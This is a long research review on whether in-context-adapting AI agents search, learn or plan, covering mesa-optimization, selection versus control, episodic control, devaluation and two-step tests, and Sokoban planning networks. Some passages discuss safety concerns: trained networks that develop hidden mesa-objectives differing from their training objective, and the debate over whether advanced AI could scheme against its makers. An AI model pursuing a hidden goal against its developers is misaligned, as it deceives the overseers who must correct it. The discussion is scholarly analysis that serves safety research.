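The same gap appeared in the results ARC Prize released on December 4, summarized in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with retained reasoning and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists it at 97.72% but doesn't name the harness.

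Scores with retained reasoning are now so close to the maximum that they hardly distinguish these models. The Standard scores still distinguish them, but they partly measure how well a model decides what to write down. A model could work out all the rules of a game and still lose points because it left one out of its notes.

The winning entry in the competition's paper track, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, instead gave a model the complete history of its observations and actions and let it search that history with code. This preserves evidence that a poor summary might have lost. Raw records were the least useful kind of memory in LaMer's experiments, but there a small model had to read them as plain text. Fox's design also comes closer to isolating learning from experience, because the history leaves out the model's earlier plans. The model still has to reason about what it finds, so planning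 in words remains part of the result.

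## Is trial and error already a form of search?

The Schema harness plans by searching a program that encodes the game's rules. The agent in the blocked corridor also goes through options until one works, but it tries them by walking. Whether that counts as search depends on the definition. AI safety researchers have argued over such definitions because they want to know when a trained network pursues an objective of its own.

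### Optimizers, thermostats and missiles

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through a space of options, such as plans or policies, for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches possible weights for ones with a low loss. A program that compares routes on a map is also an optimizer. A bottle cap isn't, because although it keeps the water in, the person who designed it did the searching. The definition concerns how a system works inside, so behavior alone can't show that a system meets it.

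A *mesa-optimizer*, the term Marks used, is a trained network that meets this definition. "Mesa" comes from the Greek for "below", because the training algorithm sits above the network. Hubinger and colleagues thought that research like RL² and the bandit networks of Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues came closest to producing one. They attributed the claim that these networks run a learning procedure to the researchers who built them, and did not say whether the networks search.

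They also gave a reason to expect mesa-optimizers from varied training. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Training has $P$ bits to spend on $N$ kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend them on tuning a response to each kind, or on building a network that does $x$ bits of optimization itself on whatever task it meets, which costs $f(x)$. The best split is

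$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose $P$ is 1,000 and each bit the network can do for itself uses up 50 of it. With ten kinds of task, each such bit takes five bits away from the tuning of every response, so training should build none of this ability and give each task 100 bits of tuning. With 100 kinds, it takes away only half a bit, so training should put everything into the network, which gives each task 20 bits instead of 10. The two options are equal at 50 kinds.

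Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It fits the finding that networks learn to adapt only when their training tasks are numerous and varied. But the formula doesn't require the work done during a task to be a search. Any general way of using experience would spread the training it needs over the tasks in the same way.

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, objected that the definition covers only one of two things that people call optimization. *Selection* makes many candidates, scores each one, and cares only about the final result, as natural selection does. *Control* follows a single course on which every step counts. A heat-seeking missile can't fly ten paths and keep the best. Demski's examples run from objects that hardly optimize at all to programs that combine both:

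| System | How it works | Search inside? |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Senses nothing and does one job | No |
| Thermostat | Measures the temperature and corrects it | No |
| Guided missile | Tracks its target with a simple model and steers by formula | Probably not |
| Chess program | Plays one game in which every move counts, but evaluates many moves before making one | Yes |

The chess program is a controller that contains a selection process. A selection process can also contain a controller, since a good search program has to choose which candidate to evaluate next without wasting computing time.

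Demski classifies the multi-armed bandit as a control problem. Its feedback "isn't just thought of as information", because the player gets each good or bad result. By this standard, the same series of attempts can be selection or control, depending on which attempts' results the player gets.

Suppose the agent in the blocked corridor already knows the side passage, worth 0.36, and notices another opening. With probability 0.3, the opening is a shortcut of 12 steps, worth 0.52. Otherwise it is a dead end, and the agent has to come back and take the side passage, which takes 24 steps in total and earns 0.04. If only the last attempt counts, the agent should look whenever at least one more attempt will follow, because looking raises its expected final return from 0.36 to 0.3 × 0.52 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.408. If every attempt counts and $k$ attempts remain, looking earns 0.408$k$ − 0.224 on average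 and not looking earns 0.36$k$, so looking is better only with at least five attempts left.

RL² trains on the reward from every attempt, so each lifetime is a control problem. The terms of MAGE's objective cancel, leaving only the reward from the last attempt (apart from the discount), so the earlier attempts are much closer to selection. Within a single attempt, though, every agent is a controller. For example, if AdA destroys an object it needs, it can't try another option until the world resets.

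### From a weather forecast to a learner

In 2020, Demski sorted trained networks into *mesa-searchers*, which search internally; *mesa-controllers*, which steer towards an outcome without searching; and *mesa-learners*, which keep learning after their weights are frozen. Mesa-searchers have worried safety researchers most, because a system that plans with a world model might model its own training. They may also be the easiest to prevent. Networks can act faster by using stored answers than by searching for them, so pressure to compute quickly would tend to replace searchers with controllers.

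Mesa-learners are harder to define, because a network that only predicts well can look as if it is learning. Demski showed this with a series of imaginary climates, to which this report adds numbers.

Suppose rain always comes in pairs of days. A network trained on this climate forecasts rain after the first wet day and sun after the second, and we wouldn't call that learning. Now suppose instead that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.1 after a dry day, 0.6 after one wet day, 0.7 after two and 0.8 after three or more. The network needs only these four numbers to make its forecasts. But on spells of rain, its forecasts improve with each wet day up to the third, although its weights are frozen. By the usual measure, it is learning the "rainy-day task" from examples.

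Suppose the rules for the weather change from month to month. In some months wet and dry days alternate, in others two wet days follow each dry one, and in others a wet spell becomes more likely to end the longer it lasts. Ten days have 1,024 possible sequences of wet and dry, so a table with a forecast for each sequence soon gets large. A short procedure might do better, such as finding the last time the same pattern of days occurred and forecasting whatever came next. It would also work on patterns that never occurred in training.

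Every network in the series models the weather and none contains a separate learner, but the last has something much closer to a learning algorithm than the first. Demski thought the distinction was meaningful but blurry, and did not know which side the reinforcement learning networks fell on. Some critics of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had placed it near the beginning of the series. They argued that when it did sums after seeing a few worked examples, it was recognizing that the task was arithmetic rather than learning how to do arithmetic.

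### A fixed skill that reads its own history

In the same exchanges, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described the bandit results as unremarkable. A player who doesn't know which arm is best has to look at past rewards to choose well. Reinforcement learning tends to find good policies, so it will find one that does this. Shah compared the policy to a program that plays the video game Pong and has to look at the ball to know where to move. On this view, policies ordinarily depend on past observations, and calling this the emergence of a learning algorithm makes it sound stranger than it is.

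The two-armed bandit table, whose rows never change, is the clearest case for this argument. The argument also applies between lifetimes. A frozen agent that has explored a thousand mazes, with its context cleared after each one, is no better at the next maze than it was at the first, because its skill at exploring unfamiliar mazes is fixed.

The Pong program and the bandit player both respond to observations, but that description leaves out the improvement that needs explaining. What the player learns from an arm's reward stays true for the whole lifetime, so its twentieth pull is better on average than its first. The ball's position is useless a second later, so the Pong program plays its hundredth rally no better than its first.

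The word "skill" also becomes less informative as the range of tasks grows. If an agent returns to wherever it found reward, we can say what the skill is and predict where it will fail. But for a network that learns to balance a pole after training on scrambled versions of other tasks, "a fixed skill at learning new tasks" is another name for a learning algorithm. Shah accepted both descriptions of the bandit networks but objected to people treating the result as news about what future systems will contain. If a good bandit policy has to track rewards, then finding a policy that tracks them gives us very little evidence about whether its weights contain a search.

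### A search carried out in the building

The opposing view is that the adapting agent is searching in the full sense, and only the location of the search differs. Hutchinson, Stephens and colleagues, a group of mostly behavioral biologists, say that search requires a functional goal, uncertainty about where the goal is, and adaptive changes of position, often with a rule for stopping. The agent in the corridor meets all of these conditions. It doesn't know which way is open, it varies its route in response to what happened, and it stops varying once a route works.

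Nothing in this list requires the candidates to be imaginary. A person solving a sliding-block puzzle can try a sequence of moves on the board and undo it, or try the same sequence mentally. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as search, and it works by running a network and measuring the result. By the same standard, a network that tries routes, observes their returns and keeps the best is searching through routes.

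Their definition still excludes much of this, because it requires the system to search internally and to represent its objective. The corridor agent's candidates are walks through a building, and its score also comes from the building. Widening "internal" to include the agent's surroundings would lose the original contrast. Planning matters here because a planner can reject a bad route without walking it. An agent that has to walk every route suffers the consequences of each mistake, and if a mistake is permanent, it may not be able to go back and try the alternative.

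The larger problem with calling this search is that many agents adapt without going through candidates. In the eleven-armed bandit, the trained network pulls the informative arm once and then chooses the best arm, which it has never tried. In the two-armed task, one loss on A makes B the better choice before the agent has pulled B. Trying things and keeping what works is probably the main way to adapt when an agent's tasks have little in common. But when a network has learned during training what structure its tasks share, it can use a single observation to rule out many candidates it hasn't tested.

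Searching in the world also gives an agent different knowledge than a map would. Someone who finds a shop by wandering mainly learns the way to that shop, while someone with a street map can find a hundred destinations. But whether an agent ends up with a route or a map depends partly on how it records its attempts. If the context holds every step, a network may be able to recover a map from it, as the maze transformer did when it took shortcuts that were not in its record.

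### Episodic control as a third way

Neuroscientists have met the same problem in animals. They commonly distinguish a planning system, associated with the prefrontal cortex, that uses a model of what actions lead to from a habit system in the striatum that acts on stored values. In *Hippocampal Contributions to Control: The Third Way* (2007), Lengyel and Dayan proposed a third system, *episodic control*, based on the hippocampus and its memory for single events.

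Whenever an episodic controller gets a larger reward than expected, it stores the sequence of situations and actions that led there. When it encounters a situation from a stored sequence, it repeats the action it took then. If several sequences fit, it follows the one that led to the largest reward. It needs no model of its environment and never updates value estimates.

This ignores everything except the best outcome so far, and a perfect planner would always do at least as well. But a real planner makes errors when it works through many branches, and these errors matter most when it has little experience. Suppose two actions have true values of 3 and 1, and that after a few tries the planner's cautious estimates are 0.6 and 0.2. If its calculations add a random error with a standard deviation of 1 to each estimate, it picks the better action only 61% of the time. Once experience has moved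 the estimates to 3 and 1, it picks the better action 92% of the time with the same errors. The habit system doesn't help early on either, because it corrects one estimate with another and needs a lot of experience.

Lengyel and Dayan tested this in simulated trees of choices with random rewards at the ends. With little experience, the episodic controller earned more reward than the error-prone planner, and it stayed ahead for longer when each choice had four branches instead of two. Further experience barely improved it, so its final performance was poor. How long it stayed ahead depended on the planner's level of error, which they set by hand. They also generated the experience by sampling every action equally often, so the simulations don't show how an episodic controller would explore.

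Episodic control closely resembles in-context reinforcement learning. Both improve within a few attempts and keep individual events in memory, and neither has to change a stored value or a weight. Marks's simple rule for Dark Room, to return to where the reward was, is nearly episodic control, except that it stores a place instead of a sequence of moves. Attention is well suited to episodic control because it retrieves the entries that best match the present situation.

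In the blocked corridor, however, a literal episodic controller does very badly because it follows the best outcome on record. If its memory holds twenty straight walks that each earned 0.6, no later failure displaces them, and it keeps walking to the block. Even in an unfamiliar building, it would repeat its first successful route, wrong turns included. Lengyel and Dayan expected a smarter version that discards unlucky memories to do better. Such an agent has begun to weigh its memories against one another, which the simple controller does not do.

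They also noted a more general difficulty. A system could recall all the episodes that resemble the present one and average them, weighted by similarity, which would turn memories of single events into a statistical model of the world. They dismissed this possibility for people, who find it hard to recall many similar events at once. A transformer can do it easily, because attention computes a weighted average over everything in the context. The line between remembering an episode and consulting a model is fairly clear in a brain with limited recall, but it can disappear in a transformer.

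Episodic control is a separate kind of mechanism, but it describes only some of the networks that adapt in context. A network that keeps a tally for each arm of a bandit doesn't replay its best pull, and the maze transformer's tagged paths are closer to planning done in advance. Lengyel and Dayan describe episodic control, their third system, as goal-directed because the outcome is part of what it recalls, and they say this makes it hard to distinguish from planning by observing behavior.

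### Is the reward a prize or a clue?

All three accounts assume that the agent has a goal, and the obvious candidate is reward. But a reward affects a network with frozen weights only as a number in its input. That number could be what the network's actions aim at, or just evidence about which task the network faces.

The eleven-armed bandit shows the second use clearly. The reward from the informative arm functions as a code, and after receiving it the network switches to another arm. If the informative arm in some new task gave a reward of 10, twice as much as the best arm, an agent that seeks reward would stay there. An agent that treats the amount as a clue would not have encountered that code before, so its next pull would depend on how its weights happened to generalize.

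How a network was trained doesn't settle the question either. Of the three main methods, only RL² trains the network directly to collect reward, while decision pretraining and Algorithm Distillation train it to predict actions. Yet in a simple bandit, all three produce networks that learn to pull the rewarding arm. An observer therefore can't tell from this behavior whether a network was trained directly to collect reward.

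Even when training does favor reward, it may produce an agent that aims at something else. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It could learn to head for doors or for red things, and either would earn the same reward in training. They call the objective that a system's behavior appears to serve its *behavioral objective*, and the objective that a mesa-optimizer actually uses in its search its *mesa-objective*. In Dark Room, too, an agent trying to return to the cell where it found the reward would make the same moves as one trying to get reward, as long as the reward stays in the same place.

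Treating reward as a clue explains how an agent identifies its task, but not why it then chooses actions that earn reward. In the two-armed bandit, training taught the network to pull B after every history that favors B. Nothing in the table marks winning as good. The earlier version of the table included an expected-reward column to help the reader, but a network could act perfectly without storing those values.

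### Varied means as evidence of a goal

Philosophers discussed a very similar problem long before these networks existed. In the 1970s, Ernest Nagel analyzed goal-directed behavior in terms of *plasticity*, the ability to reach the same end by different routes or from different starting points, and *persistence*, the ability to correct for disturbances along the way. He added a condition to exclude cases like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, where physical law ties the disturbance to the correction. Andrew Woodfield rejected accounts like Nagel's, arguing that behavior has a goal only if an inner state directed at that goal produces it. On his view, reaching an end by varied means is a sign of having a goal but isn't what having a goal consists of.

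An agent that adapts in context easily passes Nagel's test. It reaches the exit by another passage when the first one closes, and it still does so after being set back to the start. Woodfield's test is much harder to apply. The maze transformer probably represents where the reward is, since its moves in the open grid follow the direction to it. But it could represent that place without representing it as something to be reached, and the two-armed table doesn't even represent a place.

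Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope gave the two sides of this disagreement their current names in a 2024 essay on whether advanced AI systems will scheme against their makers. According to *goal realism*, a goal is a distinct component of a system, separate from its abilities, and could in principle be replaced with another. According to *goal reductionism*, talk of goals only summarizes many smaller dispositions, and the system has no separate component that is its goal. Belrose and Pope defended reductionism and argued that realism makes it too easy to imagine a capable system with an arbitrary hidden goal.

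AdA provides evidence for both sides. Its designers supply the goal as part of its input, and when they change the goal, its behavior mostly changes to match. The goal is thus almost literally a replaceable component, though it was built in rather than discovered. But AdA also tended to walk to a black cube when its stated goal was a yellow one, as a bundle of learned dispositions might. Agents such as the bandit players never receive an explicit goal. The reductionist description is simpler for them, and so far no measurement inside such a network has required a more complex one.

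This weakens the inference from varied means to a goal. The inference is weak where training could have taught a separate response to each kind of history. For example, the robot with locked wheels may only have switched between two skills it already had. The inference is stronger for the robot that lost its lower legs and began to swing its thighs, if training contained nothing like that movement. A stored set of responses can't cover cases that nobody foresaw, so whatever produced the new movement must have been more general. But it need not have been a search, and a general method of keeping a body moving forward falls short of representing a destination as a goal.

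## What tests would separate adaptation from fixed skill and from planning?

An agent that gets past a closed corridor may owe its success to a response settled in training, a comparison of routes, or its own earlier failures. One successful detour can't show which. But an experimenter can also erase the agent's memory, give it time to compute before it moves, or change what the goal is worth, and the three sources predict different results:

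| Test | Fixed skill | Adaptation in context | Planning before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First meeting with a new obstacle | Succeeds only if training covered that kind of obstacle | Often fails | Succeeds if its model includes the obstacle |
| Repeated attempts | No gain | Gains as the record grows | No gain if its model was right, otherwise a jump once it corrects the model |
| Memory wiped between attempts | No change | Back to its first-attempt score | Loses only what it had learned about this task |
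| More computing time before acting | No gain | No gain without new experience | Gain, mostly on hard problems |
| Goal moves or loses its value | Keeps to the old route | Changes after unrewarded attempts | Changes on its next choice |
| Obstacle unlike any in training | Fails the same way every time | Fails at first, improves if it tries the right kind of action | Succeeds if its model can represent the obstacle |

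These predictions are for pure cases. A planner that has to learn its map by walking also improves over repeated attempts and gets worse when its memory is wiped. The second and third tests therefore separate both kinds of agent from a fixed skill, but not from each other. For example, GPT-6 Astra's lower ARC-AGI-3 scores without its earlier reasoning could reflect lost facts or lost plans. Telling adaptation from planning requires a test based on computing time or a change in the goal. Psychologists developed the goal-change test with rats.

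### Making the reward worth less

*Outcome devaluation* makes a reward less attractive somewhere other than where the animal earned it, then checks whether the animal still works for it. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind that did not depend on pressing. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and a control group an aversion to the other food. When both groups could press the lever again, it no longer delivered anything, and the first group pressed less.

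Nothing had happened at the lever to make pressing a worse choice. If the rats had stored only that pressing was good, both groups would have pressed equally, so their pressing must have depended on some memory of which food it produced. The control group shows that the aversion did not simply reduce pressing in general.

The lever has to deliver nothing during the test, because otherwise the rats could learn from the results that pressing is no longer worthwhile. In a later experiment, *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to their sucrose pellets pressed as much as healthy rats while the lever gave nothing, but pressed less once it delivered pellets again. If the experimenters had tested only with pellets, they might have mistaken this new learning for foresight. The risk is greater with a network trained to adapt in context, which may need only one or two outcomes to change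 its behavior.

Switching the rewards off doesn't fully solve the problem for such a network, because it can also learn from a reward of zero. The bandit player in the two-armed task switches arms after a single loss, so only its first choice after the devaluation is free of new learning. One choice per rat would be very little data, but an experimenter can read a frozen network's action probabilities directly and repeat the test with as many different histories as needed.

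The result also depends on the amount of prior practice. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, reports that animals tend to press a lever less for a devalued food after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. A context filled with rewarded attempts might affect a network similarly, so an experimenter should test the network after both short and long lifetimes.

The test could use a maze where two passages lead to two tokens, one red and one blue, each worth 0.5. After the agent has visited both several times, the experimenter puts it next to the red token, where touching the token now gives a reward of −0.5, and then returns the agent to the start. An agent that keeps only a tally of reward for each passage has no reason to prefer either one, whereas a planner takes the blue passage.

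An agent that adapts in context could do either. If it keeps its whole record, it can look up where the red passage leads and then what the red token is now worth. Combining these two facts is already a short piece of planning. Devaluation therefore tests whether an agent links its actions to their outcomes, which some adapting agents may do and others may not.

### Closing a path instead

Researchers have turned the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments with rats in mazes into tests for learning algorithms. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) sort these experiments by what changes. In *latent learning*, the animal explores a maze without reward, then finds out where a reward is. The test is whether it immediately takes the shortest path there. In a *detour* task, the animal learns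 the shortest path to a reward, then a barrier blocks that path. Once the animal finds out about the barrier, it should immediately take the shortest remaining path.

The blocked corridor is a detour task in which the agent discovers the barrier by walking into it. Russek and colleagues emphasize that model-based and model-free learners are predicted to differ in kind on these tests, not only in speed. A model-based learner can choose correctly at the start of the maze as soon as it has learned about a change elsewhere, whereas a model-free learner generally has to travel from the start to the changed place before its stored values reflect the change.

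Passing the reward test doesn't guarantee passing the detour test. An agent can store a *successor representation*, a table $M$ of how often it can expect to visit each place after leaving its present one. It then combines the table with the current rewards:

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

Suppose the left passage ends in a room worth 1 and the right passage in a room worth 0.8. For each passage, the table lists one expected visit to the room at its end. If the left room's reward drops to 0, the passages' values become 0 and 0.8, and the agent goes right on its next choice without searching. If a wall closes the left passage instead, the table still lists one visit to the left room, so the values stay at 1 and 0.8 and the agent walks into the wall.

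For this reason, a test of planning needs to change a route as well as a reward. Russek and colleagues also describe improved versions of the successor representation that update the table when the agent makes a choice, or between choices by replaying past experience. These versions can handle detours, but the agent is then doing much of what a planner does.

### The two-step task

Devaluation tests yield few informative choices per animal. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that yields an informative choice in almost every episode. The player first picks one of two options. Each option usually leads to its own second stage but sometimes leads to the other option's. The second stage then either gives a reward or doesn't.

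Wang and colleagues, who trained the bandit networks, used a simplified version. We can picture the options as a left and a right door, and the second stages as a red and a blue room. The left door leads to the red room 75% of the time and to the blue room 25% of the time, and the right door does the reverse. One room gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other with probability 0.1. Which room is better changes from one lifetime to the next, but the probabilities linking doors to rooms stay the same.

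Suppose a player starts with an estimate of 0.5 for every door and room and moves an estimate halfway towards each new result. It picks the left door, ends up in the blue room, which is the rare outcome for that door, and gets a reward of 1.

A simple model-free player credits the door it chose. Its estimate for the left door rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while the right door stays at 0.5, so it picks left again. A model-based player credits the blue room, which rises to 0.75, and then works out what to expect from each door:

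- Left: 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.56
- Right: 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.69

It switches to the right door, which is the better way back to the room that just paid. The two players differ only after a rare transition:

| Result of choosing left | Model-free values (left, right) | Next choice | Model-based values (left, right) | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red room (common), reward | 0.75, 0.50 | Left | 0.69, 0.56 | Left |
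| Red room (common), nothing | 0.25, 0.50 | Right | 0.31, 0.44 | Right |
| Blue room (rare), reward | 0.75, 0.50 | Left | 0.56, 0.69 | Right |
| Blue room (rare), nothing | 0.25, 0.50 | Right | 0.44, 0.31 | Left |

Researchers therefore measure the *stay probability*, how often a player repeats its first choice, after each of the four results. A model-free player stays after any reward. A model-based player stays after a reward that followed a common transition or a miss that followed a rare one.

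Daw and colleagues had 17 people play about 200 episodes each. In their version, a common transition had a probability of 70%, each second stage offered another choice, and the chances of a reward drifted slowly. People showed both patterns. To describe the mixture, researchers combine the two sets of values with a weight $w$, a model that *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) still uses as a baseline:

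$$Q = w\,Q_{\text{MB}} + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{MF}}$$

The median weight on the model-based values was 0.39. With that weight, a player in the example above would still favor the left door after a rare, rewarded transition, but with a lead of 0.10, compared with 0.20 after a common one.

### A network that chose like a planner

Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on their version of the task, with lifetimes of ten episodes, then froze its weights and measured its stay probabilities. The network's choices matched the model-based pattern. The researchers called this surprising because the training was model-free, and neuroscientists usually take this pattern as a sign of model-based control.

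They returned to this result in a 2018 paper, which, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, also proposed that the brain's prefrontal cortex resembles such a network. *Been There, Done That* (2018) added a memory for past episodes to a related network and gave it a harder version of the task, in which a cue at the second stage refers back to an earlier episode. A model fitted to the network's choices showed the same pattern of strategies an earlier study had found in people.

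These experiments show that a network's training method doesn't determine how it learns in context. They are much weaker evidence that the network plans, and Wang and colleagues pointed out that other interpretations were possible.

### A summary that produces the same choices

In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015), Akam, Costa and Dayan simulated agents that pass the two-step test without planning.

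Their first agent uses the last result as a cue. After a reward in the blue room it takes the right door, and after a miss there it takes the left. In the red room it does the opposite. These responses never change during play, yet they reproduce the last column of the table above exactly. Akam and colleagues could detect this agent by looking at earlier episodes, because only the latest one affected its choices, whereas a model-based agent gives gradually less weight to older ones.

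Their second agent is harder to detect. It keeps a running estimate of which room currently gives more reward, and always chooses the right door if that is probably the blue room and the left door if it is probably the red room. It never works out where a door leads. Its choices looked very similar to a model-based agent's even when Akam and colleagues examined earlier episodes, and it earned about as much reward. They could tell the two apart by fitting a model of each to the choices, but this works only if the researcher includes the right model.

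A network could easily have learned the second method from Wang and colleagues' task. The two rooms give rewards exactly as the two arms do in the two-armed bandit, so the player can use the same balance of evidence to judge which is better. After one reward in the blue room, that room is the good one with probability 0.9. The average reward is then 0.66 for the right door and 0.34 for the left. Because the doors never change, training can store "right door" as the answer for every history that favors the blue room.

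Changing the task so that planning earns more reward also makes this shortcut more effective. In Daw and colleagues' version, planning brings almost no benefit. Akam and colleagues' model-based agent collected a reward in 55.7% of episodes and their model-free agent in 55.8%, and simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also showed no advantage for planning. In a simplified version with clearer differences between options, the model-based agent collected a reward in 64.9% of episodes and the model-free agent in 59.4%. But in that version, the location of the last reward is also a much better guide to the next choice.

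Akam and colleagues found another problem with the simplified version. A purely model-free agent can show part of the model-based pattern because, when it already prefers the better door, it is more likely both to be rewarded after a common transition and to stay with that door. Controlling for whether each choice was correct removed this effect for an agent that credits only the door. The effect alone probably doesn't explain Wang and colleagues' result, since such an agent would also stay more often after any reward.

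An experimenter could test for the stored shortcut by swapping the doors. Suppose the blue room is the good one, but now the left-hand door usually leads there. The experimenter lets the agent walk through both doors several times without rewards, so it can notice the change. A planner that tracks where the doors lead then picks the left-hand door and earns 0.70 on average, while an agent with the stored answer picks the right-hand door and earns 0.30. More experience doesn't help the second agent. It mostly lands in the red room and gets nothing, which strengthens its estimate that the blue room is better, so it picks the right-hand door again.

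If training had included swapped doors, a network could learn to handle them with a larger summary that covers two arrangements of the doors and two of the rooms. Each further feature with two possible states doubles the number of cases. A building with 20 passages that can each be open or closed has over a million cases, so a network that handles them is much less likely to have stored a separate answer for each than to have learned some general procedure for using the evidence.

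Even so, the behavior would not reveal that procedure. The same difficulty arises with people. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that goal-directed control, habit or a mixture of both can produce the same action. With a network, we can also vary how long it computes and examine its internals.

### More time before the first move

Sokoban suits this test because mistakes in it can be permanent. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on it using only model-free reinforcement learning. Their main network had three recurrent layers that preserved the board's spatial layout and ran three times before every move. They judged planning by its effects, namely whether a network generalizes to new puzzles, learns from limited data and makes good use of extra time.

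One test of planning is whether a trained network does better when given more time to compute. In one experiment, the network had to begin a puzzle with up to ten steps that did not change the board. It received no new information during these steps, so any improvement had to come from further computation. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the extra steps raised its success rate by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network that did not preserve the layout of the board did not improve.

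The main network also did well on the other two tests. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new puzzles of ordinary difficulty, compared with 84% for an earlier agent that simulates possible futures with a built-in model. It had trained on puzzles with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on puzzles with seven, while the earlier agent's fell by 34%. When Guez and colleagues limited training to 10,000 puzzles, the main network did 6.5% worse on new puzzles than on those it had trained on, while a smaller version did 33.5% worse.

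These results match the table's predictions for a planner, but a large set of learned rules of thumb could also generalize well, and some of those rules might need several rounds of computation to take effect. Bush and colleagues found stronger evidence of planning by reading and altering plans inside such a network.

Bush and colleagues also checked whether these plans and the benefit from extra time arise together. They saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured how accurately they could read its plans and how many more of 1,000 medium puzzles it solved when it had to stand still for five steps first. The two measures were strongly correlated, and copies benefited reliably from extra time only once their plans were well formed. This makes the time test more credible for other networks with a similar design, where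 nobody has yet looked for plans.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, and their findings complicate the test. Six extra steps raised the network's success rate by 4.7%, but the rate fell slightly beyond 16 extra steps. On puzzles where placing the first box can block the rest, the network without extra time pushed that box onto its target about four steps too early.

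The network also sometimes delayed a push that it could not undo by walking in a circle first, and its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When it was trained with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty, it stood still for more of its waiting time, but waited about as long in total. An agent that already pauses when it needs to will gain less from forced pauses, so the time test can miss planning.

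A benefit from extra time also doesn't show which kind of planning a network does, because a network that repairs one plan until it works benefits just as one that compares several plans does. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues could not find the estimates of each plan's value that a search would compare, and the puzzles on which extra time helped were not the ones a standard search program has to explore most. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search. But Bush and colleagues count the network's switch from a blocked route to another as evaluating plans.

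The two groups also got different results from altering the plans. Bush and colleagues usually changed the network's behavior as intended, but in puzzles they had designed to offer a short and a long route. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues altered single steps in difficult ordinary puzzles. Changing the network's plan for its own movements had the intended effect only 7.1% of the time, and changing its plan for a box worked 49.3% of the time. When they allowed any of the three other directions and ignored pushes that would obviously ruin the puzzle, the figure for boxes rose to 82.5%. The plans for boxes therefore seem to guide the network's play, while its plan for its own path may matter mainly in simple puzzles.

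Model-free training produced both the Sokoban networks and the two-step network, and both behaved in ways that resemble planning. But only the Sokoban networks improved with extra time, and they are the only ones in which researchers found plans and changed the behavior by editing them.

### Combining the tests

The best single experiment would combine a distant change with extra computing time. An agent first learns a maze over several attempts. The experimenter then closes a passage far from the start and places the agent next to it, so that the agent's record includes the closure without the agent having walked there. Back at the start, the agent makes one unrewarded choice. In half the trials it chooses immediately, and in the other half it first gets extra steps to compute.

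A fixed skill makes the same choice as before. An agent that learned which passage leads to reward also keeps to the old route, even with extra time, because its record contains no failed walk from the start. An agent that plans when it chooses takes the new route, and in complicated mazes it does so more often when given extra time. To check that the earlier improvement came from adaptation, the experimenter repeats the test with the record of a different maze or with false rewards in place of the true ones. If the network was using its own record, the improvement should disappear. The experimenter should also keep one kind of obstacle out of training and test it separately.

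This design wouldn't rule out a fixed skill, because the training mazes might have included distant closures that the network learned to respond to. Using a new kind of obstacle reduces this risk but makes failure harder to interpret. An agent may fail because it never learned the action the obstacle requires, as probably happened to AdA in the Spacer Tool task, rather than because it can't adapt or plan.

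Wiping memory is also a crude test, because a drop in performance may mean that the network lost what it had learned, or only that it had never had to work without a memory. Guez and colleagues trained a small network whose memory they cleared at every step, and it still solved about 95% of the easier Sokoban puzzles. When Taufeeque and colleagues later erased stored paths from a network trained to use them, it solved far fewer puzzles. For an agent trained on lifetimes of several attempts, clearing the memory between lifetimes or substituting a record from another maze is safer than clearing it in the middle of an attempt.

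The hardest case is a network that plans while it processes the record in its context. A transformer could use the newly closed passage to work out new answers for every place in the maze before it takes the agent's position into account. It would then pass one test for planning by choosing the new route at once, but fail the other because extra time wouldn't help it. A standard transformer also runs a fixed number of layers for each choice, so the only way to give it more time is to add context entries, which it may not have learned to use. The experiment that blocked the maze transformer's attention could not rule out such early computation. To test for it, an experimenter would have to edit the stored result for one passage, as Bush and colleagues edited planned routes, and check whether choices elsewhere in the maze also change.
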